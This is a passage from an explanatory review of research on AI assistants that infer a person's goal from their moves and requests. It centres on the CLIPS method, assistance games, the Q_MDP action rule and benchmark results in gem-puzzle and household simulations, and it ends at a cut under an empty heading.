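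This is good evidence that people combined the instruction with the moves, but weaker evidence that they did so by inverse planning, because the researchers didn't test a simpler rule that also used the words. The blue-door example rules out one such rule. Either door gave access to all three enclosed gems, so an observer who considered only which gems the blue door led to would have kept red as a possibility. Participants didn't, which suggests that they considered the length of the route. But a rule that favoured the gems nearest the requested door would have given the same answer, much as the latest-movement rule did on most trials in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

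Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are, and whether the theory could have fitted other plausible results equally well. The model does fairly well on flexibility, because the researchers fitted only one number to the participants' answers. This was the temperature T, which sets how much noise to expect in the players' moves. They tried values from 0.0625 to 16 and settled on 1, but the fit was good over much of that range and declined mainly above 2. However, they chose by hand, among other things, which actions to treat as salient and which examples to give Curie.

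Ying and colleagues don't report how well one half of their participants predicted the other half, which would show how close a fit was possible. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) includes this check for other Bayesian models, whose fit was generally within the range of agreement between two groups of people. For a later set of Doors, Keys & Gems puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.85 between one participant's goal judgments and the group average, so a model can match the average more closely than a typical person does. People also find some of these puzzles hard. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, by Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), 52 students played the robot in 20 scenarios adapted from the later set. They identified the principal's goal 80% of the time on average, but only 56% of the time in the hardest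 scenario.

The larger problem is that the same researchers designed the model and the test. In their instructions, the principal asked for the kinds of action that the model treats as salient, and many of the moves came from a planner like the model's. Real speakers may forget to mention a key they need, or prefer to leave more of the work to the robot. The model has only one most efficient plan for each gem, so it gives requests like these a low probability even when they fit the true goal. Ying and colleagues also noticed that the model's inferences could go wrong if the principal stood still for a few extra steps.

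Other experiments support inverse planning from actions but suggest limits. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that a Bayesian model that plans as it goes accounts well for people's judgments, which depended mainly on the actions and less on their timing. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias* (2018), participants guessed what an agent was building from a set of parts. The predictions of inverse planning correlated with their guesses at 0.765, and the fit worsened as the tasks became more complex. Small mazes with four visible gems may be among the settings where such a model matches people best.

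## How the CLIPS assistant infers a goal and decides what to do

Unlike an observer, who can wait until a team's goal becomes clear, a robot on the team has to act while it is still unsure, and its actions change the situation it is trying to interpret. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the observer's model for such a robot and called the result cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. CLIPS combines the 2020 method for inferring the goals of imperfect planners with language models that supply the likelihood of an utterance, as Zhi-Xuan explains in the 2025 doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*.

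CLIPS runs in small worlds that the researchers describe in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for the objects, actions and rules of a planning problem. At each step, the program uses what the principal did and said to update the probability of every possible goal. It then picks the robot's next action by comparing the actions' average costs across those goals.

### Assistance games

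CLIPS tries to solve an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that the person prefers paperclips, not by how much. If the robot initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate for a paperclip is now 0.75,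 so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the person has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By sending this clearer signal, the person loses 0.04 on their own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

This example also shows why assistance games are hard to solve. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a planning problem in which one decision-maker can't see everything that matters. They also showed that the only thing the robot needs to remember about the past is its current probabilities for the possible rewards. But a planner still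 has to consider every set of probabilities the robot might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe exact solutions as intractable in general, though they find a special class of games that a robot can solve quickly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient learning methods for games that the same pair plays many times.

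Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a version with goals and costs in place of a general reward. A goal is a set of acceptable end states, such as all states in which the principal holds the blue gem. The principal knows the goal and the cost of each action, but the assistant doesn't. The principal can speak at any step, and the game ends after a fixed number of steps.

CLIPS fixes a model of how the principal behaves and looks for a good response to it, instead of searching for the best pair of strategies. This turns the game into a POMDP in which only the assistant makes decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the full solution because of the computing time and because they doubt that people are as strategic as it requires.

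The assistant's help can then only be as good as its model of the principal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) warn that models based on planning, including the one in CLIPS, can differ significantly from real people. They used a model that imitates human players to train an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft. Their game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas by their count earlier assistance games, including CLIPS, have around ten or fewer. But the player and assistant don't communicate in language, so the assistant learns which house the player wants only from what the player builds and breaks.

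### From a goal to a sentence

The assistant uses a model of how a principal with a given goal would act and speak. The model draws a goal g from a uniform prior. The principal then makes a joint plan π for both players to reach that goal, and expects the assistant to follow it. In each turn, the principal takes an action from the plan and may also speak, by choosing part of the plan as a command c and putting it into words as an utterance u.

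Strictly speaking, π is a policy, which assigns a probability to every move in every situation. It therefore still applies when someone leaves the expected route. The policy is noisily rational, as in the 2023 model.

The 2023 model assumed one set of costs for everyone, but CLIPS considers four in the gem puzzle. In all four, picking something up costs the principal 5 and the robot 1, and waiting costs 0.6. The sets differ in whether the principal's other actions cost 1 or 2, and in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 1 or 5. This allows for a principal who wants the robot to do more or less than an equal share of the work. With four gems, there are 16 combinations of gem and cost set to consider.

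CLIPS also treats the principal's rationality β as unknown. It starts with probabilities for 33 values of β between 0.125 and 32 and updates them separately for each combination. If the principal takes a step that makes little sense for reaching the red gem, that makes red less likely to be the goal, but it also makes low values of β more likely if red is the goal. Another odd step then lowers the probability of red less than it would have with β fixed at a high value.

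The researchers changed the model of speech the most. In the 2023 version, an instruction had to convey all the salient actions in the plan. In CLIPS, the program follows the plan forward for a set number of steps, picks out the salient actions, and makes a command from a random subset of them. In the gem puzzle, the salient actions are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, and a command can contain up to three. In a household simulator, the salient actions are grabbing items, and the limit is four.

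Because a command can mention any non-empty subset of the actions the robot needs to take, a request can leave something out. Suppose the robot only has to pick up a red key in the plan for gem A, but has to pick up a red key, pick up a blue key and unlock a door in the plan for gem B. Plan A allows one command, while plan B allows seven because three actions have seven non-empty subsets. If all seven are equally likely, a principal who wants gem B asks for the red key alone one time in seven. A request for just the red key is therefore seven times as likely from a principal who wants gem A, but it doesn't rule out gem B.

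The program then removes the names of particular objects. If a plan has the robot pick up Key 2, for example, the command is only to pick up a red key. Plans that use different red keys can therefore produce the same command, and a person with any of these plans might say "Can you get the red key?" The utterance doesn't have to identify the key, because each plan already specifies one. When the principal's movements make some plans more likely than others, they also indicate which key the principal means.

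A language model handles only the last step, from command to words, where it scores the principal's sentence as in the 2023 model. Its prompt contains 18 examples for the gem puzzle and 12 for the household tasks.

This speaker is simpler than the one in the rational speech act model, who picks words by predicting what a listener will conclude from them. The CLIPS speaker mentions useful parts of the plan and keeps the message short, but doesn't check whether a different subset would be clearer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some reasons people prefer one utterance to another. The chance of speaking at all is fixed and the same for every goal, so only the content of a request is evidence about the goal. In the 2023 model, the fact that the principal made a request was also evidence against a gem that the principal could reach alone.

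### Updating the goal probabilities

The assistant hears the utterance but not the command behind it, so it has to add up all the ways the plan could have led to those words:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π)

The sum runs over every command the plan could produce. For each one, the program multiplies the chance that the principal would choose that command by the chance that they would word it this way. It then multiplies the total by the prior and by the likelihood of the principal's action:

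P(g, π | u, a_human) ∝ P(g, π) · P(u | π) · P(a_human | π)

Suppose the principal has one of two equally likely goals, A or B, each with one plan and two equally likely commands. Under goal A, the commands are to pick up a red key or to unlock a red door. Under goal B, they are to pick up a blue key or both a red and a blue key. The principal says "Can you get the red key?" and takes a step to the left. All the numbers are invented.

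| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the words, first command | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the words, second command | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.0105 | 0.00105 |
| Likelihood of the step | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Posterior | 0.83 | 0.17 |

For goal A, the likelihood of the words is half of 0.02 plus half of 0.001, or 0.0105. For goal B, it is 0.00105, so the words favour A by 10 to 1. The step is twice as likely under B, which reduces the odds to 5 to 1 and gives A a probability of 0.83.

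In the next turn, these posteriors become the priors, and the program repeats the calculation with whatever the principal does or says. If the principal says nothing, the program uses only the action. CLIPS considers every goal, set of costs and command, so the result is exact under the model, but the calculation becomes too slow as the number of possibilities grows.

The multiplication happens within each plan, so it doesn't assume that words and actions are independent given the goal alone. A principal who wants the robot to do most of the work might both ask for more and walk less. CLIPS can connect the larger request with the reduced walking because different costs lead to different plans for the same gem.

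Words can also provide evidence that actions can't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks, in which the next block can go at the side or on top. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person building the first shape always chooses the side, and one building the second does so half the time. Seeing a block go at the side therefore at most doubles the odds of the first shape, however high β is. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.25, this rises only to 0.4. The robot then puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape, and no block the person could have placed that turn would have prevented this.

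They solve the problem with a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. The principal in CLIPS acts efficiently and informs the assistant only through speech. A request such as "Put yours at the side too" can favour the first shape by far more than two to one. But if the principal took a few exaggerated steps towards a door as a hint, CLIPS would treat them as noise or ordinary progress.

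### Why the assistant ignores its own moves

In the 2023 experiment, the observer counted both players' moves as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some earlier models of cooperation did the same even when the observer was one of the players. They illustrate the problem with the example of an assistant that hasn't moved yet. If it treats its own inaction as part of the principal's plan, it will infer a goal that doesn't require its help.

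For example, suppose the principal wants either the red gem, which requires the robot's help, or the green gem, which doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The robot waits in any given turn with probability 0.1 in the plan for red and 0.9 in the plan for green. After three turns of waiting, the mistaken calculation makes green 729 times as likely as red. If the principal then asks for a key, and that request is 100 times as likely if the goal is red, the calculation still gives red a probability of only 0.12. The robot therefore keeps waiting, which makes green look more likely with each turn.

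A robot that acts can make the same mistake. If it gives the plan with the blue door a probability of 0.6, it might fetch the blue key. Suppose a robot would fetch that key with probability 0.9 under this plan and 0.1 under the other. If the robot then counts its own action as evidence, its probability for the blue-door plan rises from 0.6 to 0.93, although it has learned nothing new about the principal.

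Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this kind of error in terms of cause and effect. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. Anyone who sees the expert choose box 1 can be sure that the prize is there. A program without that information imitates the expert by picking a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in the box it picked. The correct probability is still one half, because the prize's location didn't influence the program's choice.

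The do-operator, a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks this difference. Writing do(a) means that someone set the action a from outside the model, so the action gives no information about what would normally have caused it. An outside observer of a team computes

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(u | π) · P(a_human, a_robot | π)

and the assistant instead computes

P(g, π | evidence, do(a_robot)) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(u | π) · P(a_human | π)

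where the products run over all the turns so far. The robot's action has dropped out of the last term. In the example with the two gems, the three idle turns now leave the probabilities at 50% each, and the request raises red to 99%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on causal notation: the assistant chooses its moves by its own rule, so they don't come from the plan in the principal's head.

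The assistant can still learn from the effects of its actions. If it unlocks the blue door and the principal walks through, the program calculates how likely that step is under each goal, given that the door is now open.

The correction is incomplete because CLIPS models the principal as always expecting the robot to cooperate. A real person who has watched a robot stand still might give up and fetch the key alone, and CLIPS could wrongly infer that the person has a different goal or plans poorly. In their tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had the simulated principal go back to planning alone once the robot's moves looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful, but the assistant's own model of the principal doesn't include this change.

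### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Once the assistant has its probabilities, it could assume that the most likely goal is the right one. CLIPS instead chooses the robot's action a that minimises

Σ P(g | evidence) · C(s, a, g)

where C(s, a, g) is the total cost to both players of reaching goal g from situation s if the robot takes action a now and both then follow a good joint plan. When the costs are uncertain as well, the sum also runs over the possible sets of costs.

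In the earlier example, goal A has a probability of five sixths and goal B one sixth. Suppose there are two red keys. The nearer one is slightly better for A, but using it up would force the principal to take a very long detour to B. These distances are again invented.

| Robot's action | Cost if A | Cost if B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the nearer key | 10 | 40 | 15.0 |
| Fetch the farther key | 10.4 | 12 | 10.7 |
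| Wait | 10.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |

The robot fetches the farther key, although the nearer one is better for A, the goal it considers most likely. Fetching the farther key is worse by 0.4 if the goal is A, but better by 28 if it isn't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. In the example, this robot would take the nearer key five times in six, for an expected cost of about 14.3. Picking at random helps when the inference is badly wrong, because the robot sometimes picks the true goal, while a robot that minimises expected cost keeps acting on its mistake. On average, though, random picking led to longer plans in their tests, by 9% in the gem puzzle and 22% in the household tasks.

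Averaging over goals protects an unlikely goal only if the average includes it. To save time, the assistant drops any hypothesis with a probability below 0.02 when it chooses an action. In the gem puzzle, a hypothesis is a gem together with a set of costs. If a gem had a total probability of 0.07, divided equally among the four sets of costs, each of its hypotheses would have a probability of 0.0175. The assistant would drop them all, and the robot might use up the only key that leads to that gem.

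### Why the rule never favours asking a question

This way of choosing actions comes from older research on POMDPs, where it is called Q_MDP. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a weighted sum of the values each action would have if nothing were hidden. The costs in the table are of this kind. For example, the cost of 10.6 for waiting if the goal is A assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next turn on. Ross and colleagues (2008), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, describe this as assuming that all uncertainty disappears after one step.

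Under this assumption, asking a question has no value, even when asking would lower the average cost. Suppose two goals are equally likely and need keys from opposite ends of the maze. The total cost is 10 if the robot fetches the right key and 30 if it fetches the wrong one, so guessing has an average cost of 20. If the robot could ask which gem the principal wanted, at a cost of 1, it would always fetch the right key, for a total cost of 11.

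Q_MDP also gives asking a cost of 11, but it gives waiting a cost of 10.6. It assumes the robot will know the goal by the next turn whether or not it asks, so the robot chooses to wait because waiting has the lower cost. If the principal is also standing still, waiting for the key, nothing has changed by the next turn and the robot waits again. Under Q_MDP, asking a question can never beat a lower-cost action that leaves the situation unchanged. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves a related result for this family of methods: when information is worth more than it costs, they fall short of the best strategy by at least the difference. Here the answer saves 10 compared with guessing and asking costs 1, so the loss is at least 9.

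Q_MDP does better when the principal keeps providing information unprompted. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applies it to a robot that helps a user steer it. The user's continuous input lets the robot learn the goal without seeking information, and constant questions would probably be frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) adds that such a robot won't work against the user just to gather information. A robot that valued information for its own sake might, for example, resist a movement to see how hard the user pushed back. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that Q_MDP can be exactly right in games where the person's first action reveals the goal to a robot that interprets it correctly.

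When a principal in the gem puzzle walks towards a door, each step gives the assistant more information. Inference is harder when the principal makes an ambiguous request and then stops to wait for the result. The CLIPS assistant can't ask what they meant, because only the principal can speak in this version of the game. Even if the assistant could speak, Q_MDP would still favour waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing Q_MDP with belief-space planning, in which the assistant works out how each action would change its probabilities and what it could do with the better information. The assistant could then ask a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking, but this would require much of the computation that Q_MDP avoids.

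## How CLIPS resolved ambiguous commands in tests

The CLIPS assistant can't ask what a request means, so it relies on the situation and on what the person has done so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested how well this works on 30 problems in the two-player gem puzzle and 25 in a simulated household. The person usually takes a few actions and then makes a request, and the assistant has to work out the goal and help.

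### The gem puzzles and the raters

In the gem puzzles, the principal speaks once, at the end of the moves the robot watches. The researchers wrote the requests, drawing on how people had communicated in exploratory studies. Some requests could refer to more than one object, as when the principal asks "Can you get the red key?" and there are several red keys. Others name only part of what the principal needs. Requests can also mention both players' actions, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The moves and words together single out one gem in some puzzles but leave several plausible in others.

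For comparison, 100 people in the United States each judged 15 of the puzzles, which gave 50 judgments per puzzle. They watched the principal's moves, read the request and ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal. They then ticked the keys the robot should pick up or the doors it should unlock. Ticking N gems earned 1/N of a point if the true gem was among them, and choosing exactly the right keys or doors earned a bonus point.

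The researchers meant this bonus to reward well-calibrated answers, but ticking a second, less likely gem never raises the average bonus. Someone who thinks blue is 60% likely and yellow 40% earns 0.6 points on average by ticking blue alone and 0.5 by ticking both. Raters who noticed this may have looked more certain than they were.

### Six puzzles and what context settled

In one puzzle that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate, the principal asks for a red key when three red keys are available. CLIPS infers that the principal wants the yellow gem and picks up Key 2, the one the principal needs to reach it.

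In another test, the principal asks about "this" door while standing equally close to two doors. The principal's moves and words together make the red gem the only likely goal, and CLIPS concludes from the inferred goal alone that the principal means Door 3. CLIPS commands record actions and colours but not distances, so the program can't take "this" to mean the nearer door, as a person might.

Context can also show that a request is incomplete. When the principal asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, CLIPS picks up both. It can do this because it uses the request only to infer the goal and is not rewarded for carrying it out as worded. For the same reason, it could depart from a request that the principal meant literally.

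A sentence about both players is evidence of how they will divide the work. In the fifth illustrated puzzle, the principal plans to pick up a red key and wants the robot to unlock a blue door. CLIPS chooses Door 4 so that the principal can go on to unlock Door 5.

The other two puzzles leave the goal uncertain. In one, the principal asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one. Three gems on the left remain plausible goals, but the yellow key on the left is a good choice for all of them, so the robot can help without knowing which one the principal wants. The last puzzle is harder because the best action depends on the goal. The principal asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two, Door 2 and Door 3. CLIPS assigns the blue gem a higher probability than the green one. Door 2 gives the most efficient route to the blue gem, but unlocking it would put the green gem out of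 reach, so CLIPS unlocks Door 3, which leads to both. The alternative assistant, which picks one goal at random, unlocked Door 2 about 66% of the time.

People handled these six situations much as CLIPS did, but context doesn't always resolve the ambiguity for them. The students tested by Saad and colleagues had the most trouble with a scenario that has two red keys, one in the open and one behind a blue door. The principal walks towards a blue key and says "Can you go get the red key?" The robot should bring the red key in the open, so that the principal can unlock both a blue and a red door. Some students chose the key behind the door instead, and others considered only gems behind a single red door.

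### Plates, forks and glasses

The household problems use the setting of VirtualHome, a simulated home built with a game engine. *VirtualHome* (2018) describes how its developers collected accounts of everyday activities from online workers and turned them into simple programs that a character in the home can carry out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote their own scenes in PDDL and say these scenes would be easy to transfer to the simulator.

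The scenes cover three tasks. Preparing food has six possible goals, while setting a table and serving drinks have twelve each. The table can be set for one to four people, and each place can have a plate, a plate and cutlery, or a plate, cutlery and a bowl. In the illustrated example, the principal puts out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The principal doesn't say how many, but CLIPS infers that the principal wants three of each.

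A principal setting the table for one or two would have no reason to put out a third plate, so six of the twelve goals remain. The request then rules out the two without cutlery. The remaining four are tables for three or four, with or without bowls, and all need at least three forks and three knives. A table for four would also need another plate, and some of the tables would need bowls. The principal mentioned neither, which counts against those goals because a principal who still needed them would sometimes ask.

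If the principal asks for cutlery before putting out any plates, the assistant stays unsure how many people the table is for. Zhi-Xuan (2024) suggests in *Research Statement* that an assistant able to speak could then ask a clarifying question.

In other problems, the command specifies the number of objects but not their type. "Can you get two glasses?" could refer to wineglasses or water glasses, but a principal who has already brought out the wine probably wants wineglasses. Ten of the household problems contain more than one request, such as "Could you find two glasses?" followed by "Get some forks as well." The request for forks shows that the principal is also serving food, which in these scenes means cheese with wine or cupcakes with juice.

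### The results

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also built two literal readers, which ignore the principal's goal and interpret the command literally. The efficient one carries out the command with the least effort, for example by unlocking the blue door nearest the robot. The naive one picks at random among the objects that fit the command. The two behave the same in the household problems, so the team used only one there.

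In the tables, precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that was chosen. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer. The first table covers the gem puzzle, and its last two columns give correlations with the raters' average answers.

| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation on goals | Correlation on help |
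|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Efficient literal reader | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Naive literal reader | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |

The researchers did not collect human judgments for the household problems.

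| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal reader | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

A perfect score on inferring the goal is impossible because some problems don't contain enough information to identify it. An assistant can still help well without knowing the exact goal. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.63 but never failed to fetch an item the principal needed. Its errors were fetching extra items, as one would expect from an assistant that knows the table needs forks but isn't sure about the bowls.

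CLIPS also chose the right help more often than people did in the gem puzzle. But the right help was whatever the optimal plan required, which is what CLIPS's planner searches for. A person who picked a key one step farther away would be marked wrong for a minor mistake. Correlation with the group's average judgment is a fairer comparison. On the choice of help, the median correlation for a single rater was 0.87, compared with 0.96 for CLIPS.

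CLIPS clearly failed on one gem puzzle, in which the principal's moves were inefficient for the true goal. It inferred the wrong gem and confidently gave the wrong help. One such failure in 30 would by itself lower precision to 0.97.

### What the words and the actions each contributed

The words-only and actions-only versions are each CLIPS without one of the two likelihoods, so comparing them with CLIPS shows what each source of evidence adds. In the gem puzzle, adding actions to words raised the probability of the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. Precision rose from 0.90 to 0.97, which is a small improvement given a set of 30 puzzles and standard errors of 0.06 and 0.03.

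The larger gain in precision was between the efficient literal reader (0.65) and the words-only version (0.90), neither of which uses the likelihood of the principal's actions. The words-only version does better because it takes into account which plans would lead someone to make the request, and many readings of a request don't fit any sensible plan. The principal's movements still affect its results somewhat, because it calculates the plans from the situation at the moment of the request, including where the principal is standing.

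In the household problems, actions mattered more for precision. The words-only version scored 0.59, slightly below the literal reader, and adding actions raised the score to 0.87. The table-setting example suggests why. Three plates on the table are compatible with a plan to dine alone unless the assistant considers that the principal chose to put them there.

Comparing plan lengths is less fair to the literal readers. Once a literal robot had carried out the request, the researchers let only the principal move in the gem puzzle, or pick up items in the household. The plans were therefore longer partly because the robot stopped helping, which a literal reader wouldn't have to do in practice. The researchers did make the gem puzzle easier for the literal reader in one respect, by reducing requests about both players to the robot's part alone. For example, "I'm getting the red key, can you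 get the blue key?" became "Can you get the blue key?"

The actions-only version is also better than its scores suggest. A pure guess among four gems has a 0.25 probability of being right, so a score of 0.31 means the principal's actions had revealed very little before they spoke. In the main test, every version stopped updating its probabilities at that point, to match what the raters had seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a test in which the assistants kept learning from the principal's later moves.

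| | Precision, gem puzzle | Plan length, gem puzzle | Precision, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, still watching | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Actions only, still watching | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

Much of the value of words to a robot that keeps watching is that they arrive early. When the actions-only robot kept watching, its plans in the gem puzzle were 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS, instead of 68%. In the household problems, it was almost as fast as the original CLIPS and finished sooner on average than the CLIPS that kept watching. That CLIPS was slower on average because of a single problem in which it and the simulated principal fell into a livelock, where both keep acting but neither makes progress.

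### An early comparison with GPT-4V

The researchers also tested GPT-4V, a late-2023 preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could take images as input, on the gem puzzles. They gave it the rules and the last frame of the animation but no worked examples. It gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, and its choices of help had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.37. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had first published the recall as 0.26.

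Many of GPT-4V's errors came from misreading the picture, such as referring to labels that weren't there or overlooking which gems were behind which doors. Its reasoning about keys and doors was fairly coherent, so the researchers expected a model to do better with a written description of the maze. When Saad and colleagues later gave GPT-4o such descriptions, it identified the goal in 85% of their 20 scenarios with seven worked examples and in 50% with a plainer prompt. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, still found that several models, including OpenAI's o3, matched people's judgments unevenly on related puzzles. The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest, and the newer models also date from 2025 or earlier.

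### How far the tests resemble real help

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have published the code and both sets of problems, so others can check how CLIPS handles each request. But they wrote the problems as well as the program, and they fitted some of the program's assumptions to the problems. They left commands about the principal's own actions out of the household model because no request in that test mentioned any. They also chose that model's prior for the principal's rationality to match the less efficient actions in the household problems. Requests from people who had never seen the model would be a harder test, particularly if they asked for something that the planner's solution doesn't require.

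CLIPS did not help any real people in these tests. The raters only watched and ticked boxes, and the plan lengths come from a simulated principal that followed a good joint plan for the true goal whenever it could. Real people might hesitate, or change their plan when they see the robot pick up an unexpected key. CLIPS assumes that the principal plans well, and it failed on the puzzle in which the principal moved inefficiently, so its advantage could shrink with less predictable partners.

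Ordinary conversation also lets people correct misunderstandings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed only one instruction in each gem puzzle because more would have made the goal trivial to infer. This limit makes the puzzles a demanding test of inference from context, but it probably overstates how much such inference helps in daily life. If a robot brings the wrong red key, a person can say "No, the other one", and even a robot that takes commands literally could then fetch the right key on a second trip.

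## What stops the method from working in larger settings

CLIPS, a language-guided inverse planning method, has run in VirtualHome as well as in small gridworlds. In VirtualHome, it used a symbolic version of the home, a list of facts such as which plate is on which table, and each problem had at most 12 possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands to go through one by one.

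### A plan for every goal

CLIPS needs a plan for every gem under every set of costs, and it revises those plans each turn. In the gem puzzle, it finds them with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising possibilities first. A search starts from the situation each possible move would produce and can explore up to 2^18 (262,144) arrangements of players, keys and doors. With 16 combinations of gem and cost set and, say, five possible moves, CLIPS could explore up to about 21 million arrangements in a single turn.

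The number of arrangements grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. In a maze with 50 open cells, two players can occupy 2,500 combinations of positions. Each key can be on the floor, with the principal, with the robot or used up, so six keys allow 4^6 = 4,096 combinations. Multiplying the two gives about 10 million arrangements, and each additional key multiplies that number by four.

CLIPS rarely has to search that far, because it uses shortcuts designed for this particular puzzle. The program works out beforehand which keys and doors each gem requires and uses this to estimate how far away the goal is. It ignores keys the goal doesn't need, and it stops searching when it reaches a path it has already found. With these shortcuts, planning ran close to real time at most steps.

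The same kind of search worked badly in VirtualHome. The program sometimes became slow without warning when the search limit was high, and its cost estimates were unstable when the limit was low. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the search with a formula they derived by hand, which gives a lower bound on the remaining cost by counting the items still missing and the movements needed to fetch them. If the table still needs three forks, picking up a fork reduces the count but picking up a wineglass doesn't, so the program can distinguish useful steps from useless ones without searching.

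The formula suits these tasks because they consist of fetching things. If a task included washing a pan before cooking in it, a count of missing items would leave out the washing, and the task would need a new formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to use general-purpose bounds that planning programs can compute from the rules of any task, but they did not test this in CLIPS.

In the household tasks, every action also has the same cost, whoever performs it. Under that assumption the best plan shares the work fairly evenly, yet people often ask a helper to fetch everything that is left. To allow for such requests, the program works out possible commands as if the principal will pick up nothing more. This is a reasonable fix for these problems, but it addresses another mismatch that a designer has to notice and correct for each new setting.

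### The number of possible commands

CLIPS also has to score the principal's words against every command that a plan could produce. If a plan contains n salient actions and a command can mention up to K of them, the number of commands is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions from n. The limit K was 3 in the gem puzzle and 4 in the household.

| Salient actions in the plan | Commands with up to 3 actions | Commands with up to 4 actions |
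|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 175 | 385 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 6,195 |
| 50 | 20,875 | 251,175 |

Each goal has its own plan, and so its own list of possible commands. With 12 goals and 50 salient actions in each plan, there would be about three million pairs of goal and command. The language model's score depends only on the command, so a command that appears in several plans needs only one score. But even if all 12 plans shared the same commands, the model would have to compute 251,175 scores. If the examples in the prompt bring each query to 500 tokens, the model would have to process about 126 million tokens before the robot could respond to a single request, such as "Could you get the forks?"

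The real lists are shorter because CLIPS discards some combinations. In the gem puzzle, it leaves out commands with more than two kinds of action, commands in which only the principal acts, and commands that spell out a chain of steps, such as picking up a key and then handing over the same key. Leaving out the names of particular objects can shorten the lists far more. For example, a plan might require the robot to fetch four plates, four forks, four knives and four bowls. Choosing up to four of these 16 objects gives 2,516 commands, but only 69 if objects of the same kind count as the same. This doesn't help when all 16 objects are different, as they might be on a shopping list.

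Raising K to cover longer requests makes the problem worse, but a low K leaves some requests without a complete command. With a limit of four, no command can list three forks and three knives, so CLIPS has to match "Could you get the forks and knives?" with an incomplete command, such as two of each.

### What people have to write by hand

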